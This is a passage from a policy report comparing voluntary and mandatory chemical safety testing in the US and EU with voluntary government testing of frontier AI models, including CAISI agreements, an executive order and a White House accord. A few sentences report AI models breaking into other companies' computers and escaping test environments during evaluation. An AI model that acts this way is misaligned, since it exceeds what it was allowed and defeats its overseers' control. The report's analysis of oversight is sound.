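The success was incomplete because manufacturers outside the program kept making PFOA abroad, and some of the replacement chemicals have also raised health concerns. The companies had also agreed to phase out a product, which is different from agreeing to study one. A company can replace a chemical and keep its customers, but new tests may give customers a reason to leave.

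### Free-riding among AI developers

Each AI developer has its own models, and evaluating one provides fairly little information about a rival's. A developer therefore cannot get its model tested for free by waiting for a competitor to do the testing, as the makers of the orphan chemicals could.

Developers can still free-ride on the benefits they share, such as the industry's reputation. If one company's model helps someone carry out an attack, the public may well blame AI companies in general, as it blamed chemical companies after Bhopal. Developing a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen takes money and scarce experts, but once a developer publishes its method, others can copy it. And if voluntary evaluations persuade legislators that no law is needed, developers that refused the evaluations also avoid regulation.

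Most of the cost of joining, c, probably comes from delay. If an evaluation holds up one developer's release for four weeks, its rivals have four weeks to win its customers, but if every developer is held up equally, none loses ground to the others. So c depends on what competitors do, and a developer gains the most from skipping the evaluation when all its rivals are waiting.

This also means that a threatened mandate may give a developer no reason to join. A law that delays everyone could cost it less than volunteering alone, making m smaller than c. It might even ask for the law, as some chemical companies asked for test rules. A developer that expects to release faster than its rivals, or to escape the law, would prefer neither the law nor voluntary testing.

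Developers can avoid most of the burden of testing by agreeing only to evaluations that never delay a release. An evaluator that needs their cooperation will be under pressure to accept those terms. High participation could then mean only that the program requires little, as it did in the first tier of the children's chemical program.

The small number of frontier developers should make joining more likely. As with PFOA, a refusal by a leading company would be easy to notice and could make a law more likely. The Responsible Care results suggest that large, well-known companies that depend heavily on AI will join first. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere has less reason to, and so does one based in a country where the threatened law would not apply. (A later section looks at which developers have actually joined.)

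But partial participation is a bigger problem for AI than the ten-firm example suggests. In Dawson and Segerson's model, participants make up for free-riders by cutting their own emissions further. In the HPV Challenge, one sponsor could supply the data for a chemical that five companies made. If seven of ten AI developers have their models evaluated, the other three developers' models remain unevaluated, however thoroughly the seven test their own.

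A developer could benefit substantially from joining a voluntary testing program. Evaluators may find a dangerous flaw before customers do, and a business choosing between two similar models may prefer the one that outsiders have tested. But if customers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, a developer gets much the same credit for either. Responsible Care members were in that position before the program introduced certification, because they could use its name while grading their own progress.

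## When did chemical testing become a legal duty, and did that work?

EPA proposed its first test rule for orphan chemicals in December 2000 and finalized it in March 2006. By then the HPV Challenge's deadlines for final data had passed, and the rule's list had shrunk from 37 chemicals to 17.

When EPA launched the Challenge, it promised to issue test rules if voluntary testing fell short. The European Union went much further in 2007, when it made safety data a condition of selling a chemical. Congress strengthened EPA's powers in 2016.

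### How EPA's backstop worked

EPA's press release *Voluntary Health, Safety Testing for Chemicals to Be Expanded* (2000) announced a test rule for 39 chemicals. The text EPA published five days later was only a proposal, and it listed 37 chemicals.

EPA used exposure as its grounds for requiring tests, so it didn't need any evidence that a chemical was toxic. Under a 1993 policy, it generally considered production substantial at a million pounds a year, and exposure substantial at 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the public.

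The final rule, EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006), accounts for all 37 chemicals:

- 13 had gained sponsors since the proposal, 11 of them on the direct route and two on the international one.
- 7 had fallen below a million pounds a year.
- 17 stayed in the rule.

Nine months later, EPA's *Revocation of TSCA Section 4 Testing Requirements for Coke-Oven Light Oil (Coal)* (2006) removed one more chemical, leaving 16.

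The 13 chemicals that companies volunteered late are the best evidence that the threat of a rule had some effect. Nobody had sponsored them in the program's first two years, and companies came forward after EPA proposed to require testing. Some might have done so anyway, since they had five years to change their minds. EPA also took a risk by accepting their promises, because it would have to start another rule if a sponsor failed to deliver.

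Companies had to report their results by May 2007, 13 months after the rule took effect. EPA could ask for existing studies more quickly. In August 2006, *Health and Safety Data Reporting; Addition of Certain Chemicals* (EPA, 2006) required makers of orphan chemicals to hand over certain unpublished research. A companion rule (EPA, 2006) required reports on production and exposure. EPA had held the powers behind both rules since 1976 but did not apply them to these orphans until eight years into the Challenge.

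EPA took about two and a half years to finish its second test rule. It proposed the rule in *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Second Group of Chemicals* (2008) and finished it in January 2011, covering 19 chemicals, according to PCI Magazine's *EPA Requires Testing of 19 Widely Used Chemicals*. A third rule, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011), followed that October and covered 15. In 2013, GAO told Congress that such rules could take three to five years to finish, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the testing.

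Once a rule was final, companies did most of the testing. The three rules covered about 45 different chemicals, counting only once the five that appeared in both the first and second rules. EPA's *Sunset dates of chemicals subject to final TSCA section 4*, a table from November 2018, lists six as having no company to do the testing and three as still being tested. Some of the six may have had no company left making them. For nearly all the others, about four-fifths of the total, the table gives a date on which the testing requirement expired or would expire, which implies that companies had submitted the data.

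That is a better rate than the 51 percent of sponsored chemicals that had final data in July 2007. But EPA's table came seven years after the last rule, and companies in the voluntary program kept delivering data after 2007. The larger problem was that the rules covered so few chemicals.

### The last 45 chemicals

EPA's *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (October 2011) gives a full count of 508 orphans. That is much larger than the 265 Denison counted in 2007, apparently because EPA included orphans that companies no longer made in high volumes.

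| What had happened to the orphans by October 2011 | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| Production had fallen below a million pounds a year | 405 |
| EPA had put them in a test rule or received adequate data another way | 63 |
| Still without adequate data | 40 |

So 80 percent of the orphans left the program without anyone having to test them. In *No orphan left behind*, Denison and Tracy doubted that production had stayed low for all of them, because companies reported their volumes infrequently.

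EPA added five chemicals whose sponsors had withdrawn, bringing the total to 45. It thought it could show enough exposure to require tests for 23 of them. It lacked that evidence for the other 22, so it proposed a "significant new use rule" for those instead. The rule would require a company to notify EPA at least 90 days before putting one of these chemicals in a consumer product, or using it in a way likely to expose 1,000 or more workers at a single company. EPA could then restrict the new use before it began.

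EPA meant the two proposals to work together. If a manufacturer persuaded EPA that too few people were exposed to its chemical to justify a test rule, EPA intended to move the chemical to the notice rule. The manufacturer could then avoid testing, but it would have to tell EPA before expanding into the listed uses. Under the earlier rules, EPA would have dropped the chemical and might not have noticed if exposure later grew.

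The law firm Bergeson & Campbell called this approach novel in *EPA Issues Proposed and Final HPV Test Rules*. Denison and Tracy supported it and wanted EPA to extend it to sponsored chemicals whose base sets were still incomplete.

*Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2012) announced a public meeting on the plan, but EPA's table of final test rules from November 2018, twenty years after the Challenge began, contains no rule requiring tests of the last orphan chemicals.

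### Europe's rule: no data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation and Authorization of Chemicals) took effect on June 1, 2007. A company that makes or imports a metric ton or more of a chemical a year has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and include safety data. Without a registration, the company cannot legally sell the chemical. GAO compared the American and European laws that August and found that the main difference was that EPA had to justify each request for new tests, while REACH required companies to provide safety data from the start.

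The required data increase with the amount each company makes or imports. Each row below adds to the one before it.

| Metric tons a year | Main health data added | Deadline for most chemicals already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Short-term poisoning, skin and eye irritation, allergy, genetic damage | May 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study and a screen for reproductive harm | May 2018 |
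| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day study and a full study of harm before birth | May 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Further reproductive studies and, in some cases, cancer studies | November 2010 |

Some especially hazardous chemicals had earlier deadlines, but a company registering one to ten tons of an older chemical could often skip the health tests if nothing suggested the chemical was dangerous.

The Challenge covered chemicals with volumes of at least a million pounds (about 454 metric tons) a year. Its base set was roughly what REACH requires starting at 10 tons a year, so REACH requires considerably more for most chemicals on the HPV list. REACH also applies to thousands of chemicals that the Challenge did not cover.

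REACH also made delay hurt companies. Companies kept selling untested chemicals while EPA spent five years on a test rule, but a company that missed a REACH deadline lost its right to sell the chemical in Europe.

By the last deadline, companies had registered about 21,500 chemicals. The European Commission had expected around 30,000 when it planned the reform in 2001, but nobody knew how many chemicals companies sold at these volumes, and some companies may have dropped products instead of paying for the data. The total was still about ten times the number of chemicals companies had sponsored in the Challenge, and companies had already submitted files for them rather than only promising to.

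### What the registration files left out

Many of the files were incomplete. Before it issues a registration number, the agency checks that a company has supplied the required information or given a reason for leaving it out. It judges the quality of the studies only in a later "compliance check," which the law originally required for only 5 percent of files. As in the HPV Challenge, companies made the initial judgment, which the authority checked later.

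German government scientists who screened registrations for high-volume chemicals reported in 2018 that roughly a third fell short of the legal requirements. That year, the European agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the files it checked. But the agency picks files that look likely to have gaps, so the German figure is probably the better guide to registrations in general.

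To avoid new animal tests, companies relied heavily on read-across, which uses data on one chemical to predict the properties of a similar one. The agency often found their explanations inadequate, as EPA's reviewers had under the Challenge. Weak comparisons between chemicals remained a problem after submission became compulsory.

The EU responded in 2020 by raising the minimum share of registrations to be checked from 5 to 20 percent, with a deadline of the end of 2023 for larger volumes and 2027 for smaller ones. The agency says it had checked about 21 percent of full registrations by the end of 2023. When it finds a gap, it can order the company to supply the missing study, which EPA could not do in the Challenge without first writing a test rule.

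REACH also gave the public better access to information. GAO noted that REACH required companies to disclose more than American law did and limited what they could claim as confidential. The European Chemicals Agency publishes much of the registration data online, which is partly why outsiders know so much about the faults in the files.

The Commission has been planning to revise REACH, partly to simplify it. It intended to publish a proposal by the end of 2025, but that September its internal review board gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion, and the proposal was delayed.

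### What Congress changed in 2016

President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act on June 22, 2016. It amended TSCA in four relevant ways.

1. EPA can require tests by order. An order does not have to go through a proposal and public comments, as a test rule does, although EPA has to explain why it needs the data and why it chose an order.
2. EPA has to make a finding on the risk of every new chemical before a company can manufacture it. If it has too little information to judge, it has to restrict the chemical or hold it back until it gets more.
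3. EPA has to review existing chemicals by fixed deadlines, starting with ten. It has three years to evaluate a chemical, with a possible six-month extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it has to propose restrictions within another year and finish them within two.
4. Many claims of confidentiality expire after ten years unless the company renews them. GAO had recommended a time limit in 2005.

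Unlike REACH, the act sets no general duty for companies to test the chemicals they already sell and no minimum set of tests for new ones. EPA still has to decide, chemical by chemical, which tests to require.

As of April 2026, EPA had issued the new orders for nine of the 20 chemicals it chose to evaluate after the first ten. It also has a plan to order tests on PFAS, a large family of persistent chemicals that includes PFOA. The plan sorts PFAS into more than 20 categories, so that data on a few members of a category can help EPA assess the rest.

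Companies can still challenge an order in court. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit threw out an order for a study of how the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane affects bird reproduction, because EPA had not supported its need for the study with substantial evidence. EPA can issue orders faster than rules, but it has to justify them in much the same way.

### EPA's missed deadlines

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of the amended law's deadlines since 2016.

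EPA published its plans for the first ten existing chemicals on time, but it finished nine of the ten evaluations two to seven months late, even after a six-month extension. It proposed restrictions on one type of asbestos four months late, and it had not proposed any for the other nine chemicals by GAO's February 2023 report.

EPA said it had too few staff. Congress had given it much more work, but its funding for the program stayed roughly level for six years. The law also let EPA charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of its costs, but by EPA's account the fees brought in only about 13 percent of a cost estimate that was too low. In 2019, officials had told GAO that they were still building the program while running it.

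Lawsuits and policy changes caused further delay. According to GAO, opponents challenged three of the four rules that set out how EPA would apply the new law. In 2021, EPA reopened its first ten evaluations. The original versions generally assumed that workers always had protective equipment and used it properly, and some left out pollution that other laws covered.

EPA's record was worst on new chemicals, where it typically completed under 10 percent of its reviews within the standard 90 days. The amendments required it to reach a decision on every submission. Before then, it had made formal findings on only about 20 percent and let the rest go ahead when the time ran out.

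When EPA is late reviewing a new chemical, the company now has to wait. The wait protects the public from unreviewed chemicals, but it can also keep safer products off the market and gives manufacturers a strong reason to lobby for faster or looser reviews.

### Delays and loosening since 2025

EPA had finished its original evaluations of the first ten chemicals by early 2021, but five of them still had no final restrictions in 2025. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *TSCA Reg Agenda Spring 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary of the government's plans, lists final rules expected in 2026 for three of the five. EPA did not expect to propose rules for the other two, a flame retardant and the solvent 1,4-dioxane, until 2026.

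*Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025) brought EPA's regulations for new chemicals into line with the 2016 law, more than eight years after it passed. In January 2025, the Environmental Defense Fund asked a federal court to review the regulations.

EPA has delayed even a rule that requires no new tests. The rule orders companies to submit their unpublished health and safety studies on 16 chemicals. EPA's *Certain Existing Chemicals; Request to Submit Unpublished Health and Safety Data* (2025) postponed the deadline, and its *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule* then postponed it by another year, to May 21, 2027.

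EPA has also proposed to narrow some duties. One of its rules requires every company that has made or imported PFAS since 2011 to report the chemicals' uses, volumes and hazards. In November 2025, the agency proposed exemptions that it said would cut unnecessary or duplicate reporting. In September 2025, it had proposed to undo parts of its 2021 approach to evaluating existing chemicals, including how it treats workers' protective equipment.

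None of this required Congress to change the law. An agency can weaken a legal duty considerably by moving deadlines and adding exemptions, so a mandate's effect also depends on whether the agency wants to enforce it and can afford to.

### Mandatory reporting of nanomaterials

Since 2013, France has required companies to declare each year any nanomaterial they make, import or distribute in amounts of 100 grams or more. In the first year, several hundred organizations filed more than 3,400 declarations covering about 500,000 metric tons. Britain's voluntary scheme had collected 11 submissions in two years, and the EPA's had collected reports on 123 materials in its first year.

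The comparison exaggerates the difference. In France, both manufacturers and distributors have to file, so one material can appear many times as it moves along the supply chain. The British scheme also called for a broader set of safety data. Even with generous allowances for both, the French register reached far more companies.

The French health agency ANSES reviewed several years of declarations and reported in 2020 that much of the information describing the materials was missing or too poor to use.

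EPA issued a reporting rule in January 2017, nine years after it started its voluntary program. Companies that had made or processed nanomaterials in the previous three years had to report once, by August 2018. Those planning a new form of a material generally have to report 135 days before they start. Companies have to report information they already have or can reasonably find out, including any health and safety data, but they do not have to run new tests.

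So a mandate largely solved the problem of companies not answering, at least in France. It did not produce the toxicity studies that EPA hoped for in 2008. EPA's rule is similar in scope to the basic part of its voluntary program, and no mandatory program replaced the in-depth part.

### Why the laws changed

Critical audits helped, but slowly. In 2005, GAO suggested that Congress make it easier for EPA to require tests on chemicals made in large amounts. Sponsors of two reform bills cited GAO's work in 2008. Neither bill became law, though GAO lists its advice as "implemented" because of them. In 2009, GAO repeated that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily, and pointed to the European law as an alternative. Congress did not act until 2016.

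REACH weakened the industry's case against reform. American companies that sold in Europe already had to produce safety data for their European registrations, so supplying it to American regulators would cost them less. It was also harder for them to argue that such a law was unworkable while they were complying with one.

Pressure also came from the states. California, Washington and Maine passed chemical safety laws in 2008, and others followed, so national manufacturers faced the prospect of different restrictions and reporting rules in each state. The American Chemistry Council published principles for reforming TSCA in 2009 and later supported the 2016 act, which limits new state restrictions on a chemical while EPA evaluates it and after EPA has acted. The House passed the final bill 403 to 12.

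In the model of joining, Europe had lowered m, the cost of a federal mandate, and the states had made it more expensive not to have one. These changes probably explain the timing better than the audits do, because GAO had been making similar criticisms since the 1990s, when the industry had much less to gain from a new law.

The EU adopted REACH mainly in response to a mandatory system that left most of the work to governments, much as TSCA did, and not to a failed voluntary program. European law had required companies to test new chemicals since 1981, but it largely exempted about 100,000 older ones. Governments were supposed to review the most important of these, but they had put only 141 on their priority lists, and the reviews went slowly.

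### Did the voluntary programs delay the laws?

There is a good case that the voluntary programs delayed some specific requirements. EPA put off test rules for the orphans, the chemicals no company had sponsored, to give companies more time to volunteer. It never issued any test rules for the children's program. It finished its reporting rule for nanomaterials 12 years after an outside group urged it to write one.

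It is harder to show that the programs delayed new legislation. According to GAO's 2007 comparison, EPA turned to them partly because test rules were difficult, so the programs were as much a result of the weak law as a reason it survived. EPA wrote test rules so slowly that it probably would not have produced hundreds of them even without the Challenge. The industry did use the Challenge's results to argue that companies were already providing the data. This may have made reform seem less urgent, but nobody can say how many years of delay, if any, resulted.

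The programs also made it easier to write the mandates that followed. In the first orphan rule, EPA used the base set from the Challenge and asked companies for the same kind of robust summaries. EPA knew which chemicals to target because it had a list of those no company would sponsor. Audits of the programs then gave reformers evidence that voluntary requests were not enough, and EPA eventually said the same about the children's program.

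There is less evidence that the programs built trust. Environmental Defense helped launch the Challenge but became its most persistent critic within a few years. The 2016 act won broad support, but the industry had more practical reasons than trust to back it.

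## Who takes part in voluntary AI model testing, and what have they agreed to?

Five developers, all American-owned, have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six companies have signed a separate White House accord on internal safety controls and outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have joined both agreements, and no Chinese or European company has joined either.

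A testing agreement gives government evaluators a model to examine, whereas the accord commits a company to hiring an auditor to check whether the company's controls work. The auditor may never test a particular model for dangerous abilities.

### Early promises, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia and seven others joined that September. The promise applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and it did not specify any tests.

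At a British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several leading developers agreed that governments should help test their models before and after release. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to do this testing. But in April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute a model to test before release.

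The next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had the broadest membership. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, explaining how it would measure severe risks and when it would hold back a model. The commitments were looser on outside testing, requiring companies only to consider external evaluations "as appropriate."

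In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed the companies that had published such frameworks. The list included ten of the original 16 signatories, so 63 percent had kept their promise to write one. Writing a framework is much easier than submitting a model for testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first formal testing agreements in the United States in August 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements led to tests later that year, when the American and British institutes jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. But the agreements did not require anyone to publish results,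 and they did not cover the other frontier companies.

### What the five developers agreed with CAISI

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, gives the main terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release and do related research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in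 classified facilities.

CAISI has deeper access than EPA had in any of its voluntary chemical programs. CAISI's staff can run their own tests on the models, while EPA mostly read summaries of studies that companies had chosen. But NIST did not announce how long before release a developer has to provide a model, which models the agreements cover, or what happens if a developer doesn't provide one.

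By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Like EPA's count of 2,200 sponsored chemicals, this figure needs careful interpretation. It includes tests done after release as well as before, and CAISI may have evaluated one model several times. Some tests also involved companies that had made no agreement with CAISI. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The total therefore shows that CAISI is doing a fair amount of testing, but not how many of the five developers' models it tested before release.

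### The pressure on Meta

Meta was the most obvious company missing from CAISI's list. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that the White House called on Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. It is unclear whether Meta has signed a testing agreement since then. It signed the White House accord in September, but the accord does not include a promise to give the government a model.

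As in the PFOA program, so few companies were eligible that officials could single out the one that was missing.

### Testing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has probably done more voluntary model testing than any other government body outside the United States. In December 2025, it reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models since 2023. Google has said it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3, released in November 2025.

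The institute also tested Mythos, a model that Anthropic decided in 2026 not to release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the British testers found Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same attack would take people about 20 hours.

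As in the United States, developers take part by choice. A developer could in principle satisfy both governments with one round of tests, as happened with the joint evaluations in 2024. That would reduce the burden of joining, much as the HPV Challenge did by letting companies use the international route.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Mythos also helped bring about a second American testing process, separate from CAISI's. By May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to new models with strong cyber abilities. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could legally make developers take part. They proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before general release.

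President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows.

1. The government develops a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
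2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." The government has to protect the developer's trade secrets and confidential information.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These would be organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that could use early access to strengthen their defenses before everyone else gets the model.

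A developer can give the government up to 30 days to test a model before its limited release, so the total time before public release could be longer. For example, a developer that wants to give a group of power companies a new model on September 1 could let the government start testing on August 2, and release the model to the public later. A developer that gave the government only three days would also be within the terms of the order. An earlier, unsigned draft set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

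The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also covers much less than the term "frontier model" suggests. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the process, and CAISI's parent agency has only an advisory role.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the process would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the threshold left out too many models, or the review was too short. Developers that take part may face probing questions about how they built a model and what their own safety tests found. In return, they get a closer working relationship with the security agencies.

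It is also hard to count who takes part because, unlike the HPV Challenge, AI model testing has no public list of what is eligible. The test for eligibility is classified, and a developer has to come forward before the government tells it whether its model is eligible. An outsider therefore cannot tell a developer that declined to take part from one whose model fell below the threshold.

### The unpublished framework

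The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the tests were final but gave no details of what they measured or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during testing.

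*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and reportedly OpenAI and Google as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already visited to discuss them. These contacts show which companies the government most wanted to involve, but an invitation is weaker evidence of commitment than an HPV sponsor's letter, which at least named a chemical and a date.

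CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still not public. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to companies. Developers can hardly volunteer without seeing the terms, so early participation may have depended largely on who got the preview.

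The main criteria still appeared to be secret a month later. On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was no public definition of a covered frontier model and no established criteria for trusted partners. (A later section covers its criticism of the classified process.)

### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that each company should set up:

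1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
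4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the first draft, according to news reports collected in Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the other leaders agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

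The accord set no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord's closest chemical precedent is probably Responsible Care rather than the HPV Challenge, because the accord also consists mainly of management practices. It improves on Responsible Care by including outside auditors from the start.

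On December 3, the White House published the companies' first deadlines, which they had agreed on at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
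| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The dates make it easier to see whether the companies are keeping their commitments. But none is a deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet them all by the end of January without any outsider having tested a model. They are like the HPV Challenge's deadlines for signing up and submitting a test plan, and there is no date yet for the equivalent of its final data.

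### How many developers take part?

EPA's method for nanomaterials, comparing participants with an outside inventory, also works for AI developers, with similar weaknesses.

One possible starting list of AI developers is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its December 2025 edition graded eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It included no European developer and left out several large companies that build their own models. Adding Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and China's Moonshot AI brings the list to 13. Several of the 13, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

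| Developer | Country | Original Seoul signatory (2024) | CAISI testing agreement | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | US | Yes | Not by June 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon | US | Yes | None announced | No |
| Nvidia | US | No | None announced | Yes |
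| Mistral | France | Yes | None announced | No |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | None announced | No |
| Alibaba | China | No | None announced | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | None announced | No |
| Moonshot AI | China | No | None announced | No |

The participation rate depends on which developers one counts.

| | The index's 8 | All 13 | The 8 American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | 6 (75%) | 9 (69%) | 7 (88%) |
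| CAISI testing agreement | 4 (50%) | 5 (38%) | 5 (63%) |
| White House Accord | 5 (63%) | 6 (46%) | 6 (75%) |
| A government is known to have tested a named model before release | at least 3 (38%) | at least 3 (23%) | at least 3 (38%) |

The last row is the only one based on tests rather than promises. The three developers in it are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the true number is probably higher because CAISI has tested unreleased models without naming them.

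Participation is lower for testing agreements than for the Seoul commitments, in which companies mainly agreed to publish a document. Chemical companies were similarly more willing to share information than to run new tests, but the evidence for AI is weaker. Two companies account for the gap among American companies, and one of them, Meta, may have signed a testing agreement since June. Mistral and Z.ai account for most of the rest of the gap, and it isn't clear that an American agency ever asked either of them for a model.

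The White House chose the guests for the lunch at which the leaders agreed to the accord, so a company's absence from the list of signatories does not mean that it refused. In the chemical programs, by contrast, EPA invited every eligible company.

A longer list of developers would lower the rates. China alone has many smaller developers, and adding five with no agreements would cut the share with a CAISI agreement from 38 to 28 percent. But counting developers equally understates the importance of those that have signed, as it did for the big polluters in EPA's 33/50 program. The five with CAISI agreements include the three American companies that most often release the strongest models. So 38 percent is probably too low as an estimate of how often governments see the most dangerous new models first.

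It may be about right for open-weight models. Governments can test these without permission once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But by then other people have copies that the developer can't take back. Apart from the commitments made at Seoul, the open-weight specialists on the list have promised very little testing before release.

### Why these companies joined

The earlier model of joining predicted that well-known companies that depend heavily on AI would join first. Anthropic and OpenAI did sign the first two agreements with the American institute. The prediction fits large companies with other sources of income less well. Microsoft agreed to government testing but did not join the accord. Nvidia joined the accord but did not agree to government testing. Amazon has joined neither, although it made promises in both 2023 and 2024.

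Ball and Frazier argued that developers had two good reasons to accept voluntary testing. A company that skipped it would look terrible if criminals then used its model in a wave of attacks, and a voluntary system was the best way to keep a mandatory one "off the table." The first reason corresponds to r, a company's private gain from joining, and the second to p, the chance of a mandate.

By September, the first reason was probably the stronger one. Trump opposed federal legislation, so the six companies were unlikely to face a new federal law soon. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*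 (2026).

The government can also pressure a company without a testing law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Such an order is a much quicker threat than EPA's test rules were. A developer that has seen this happen to a rival may hesitate to refuse a request for 30 days of access.

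## How much do voluntary AI evaluations cover, and do they finish before release?

By July 2024, 16 companies had promised the Biden White House that they would test their AI models for a list of risks that included hacking and biological weapons. By the end of that year, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for everything on the list.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached that count by turning the companies' eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outside testers. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

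The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. All of them had described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

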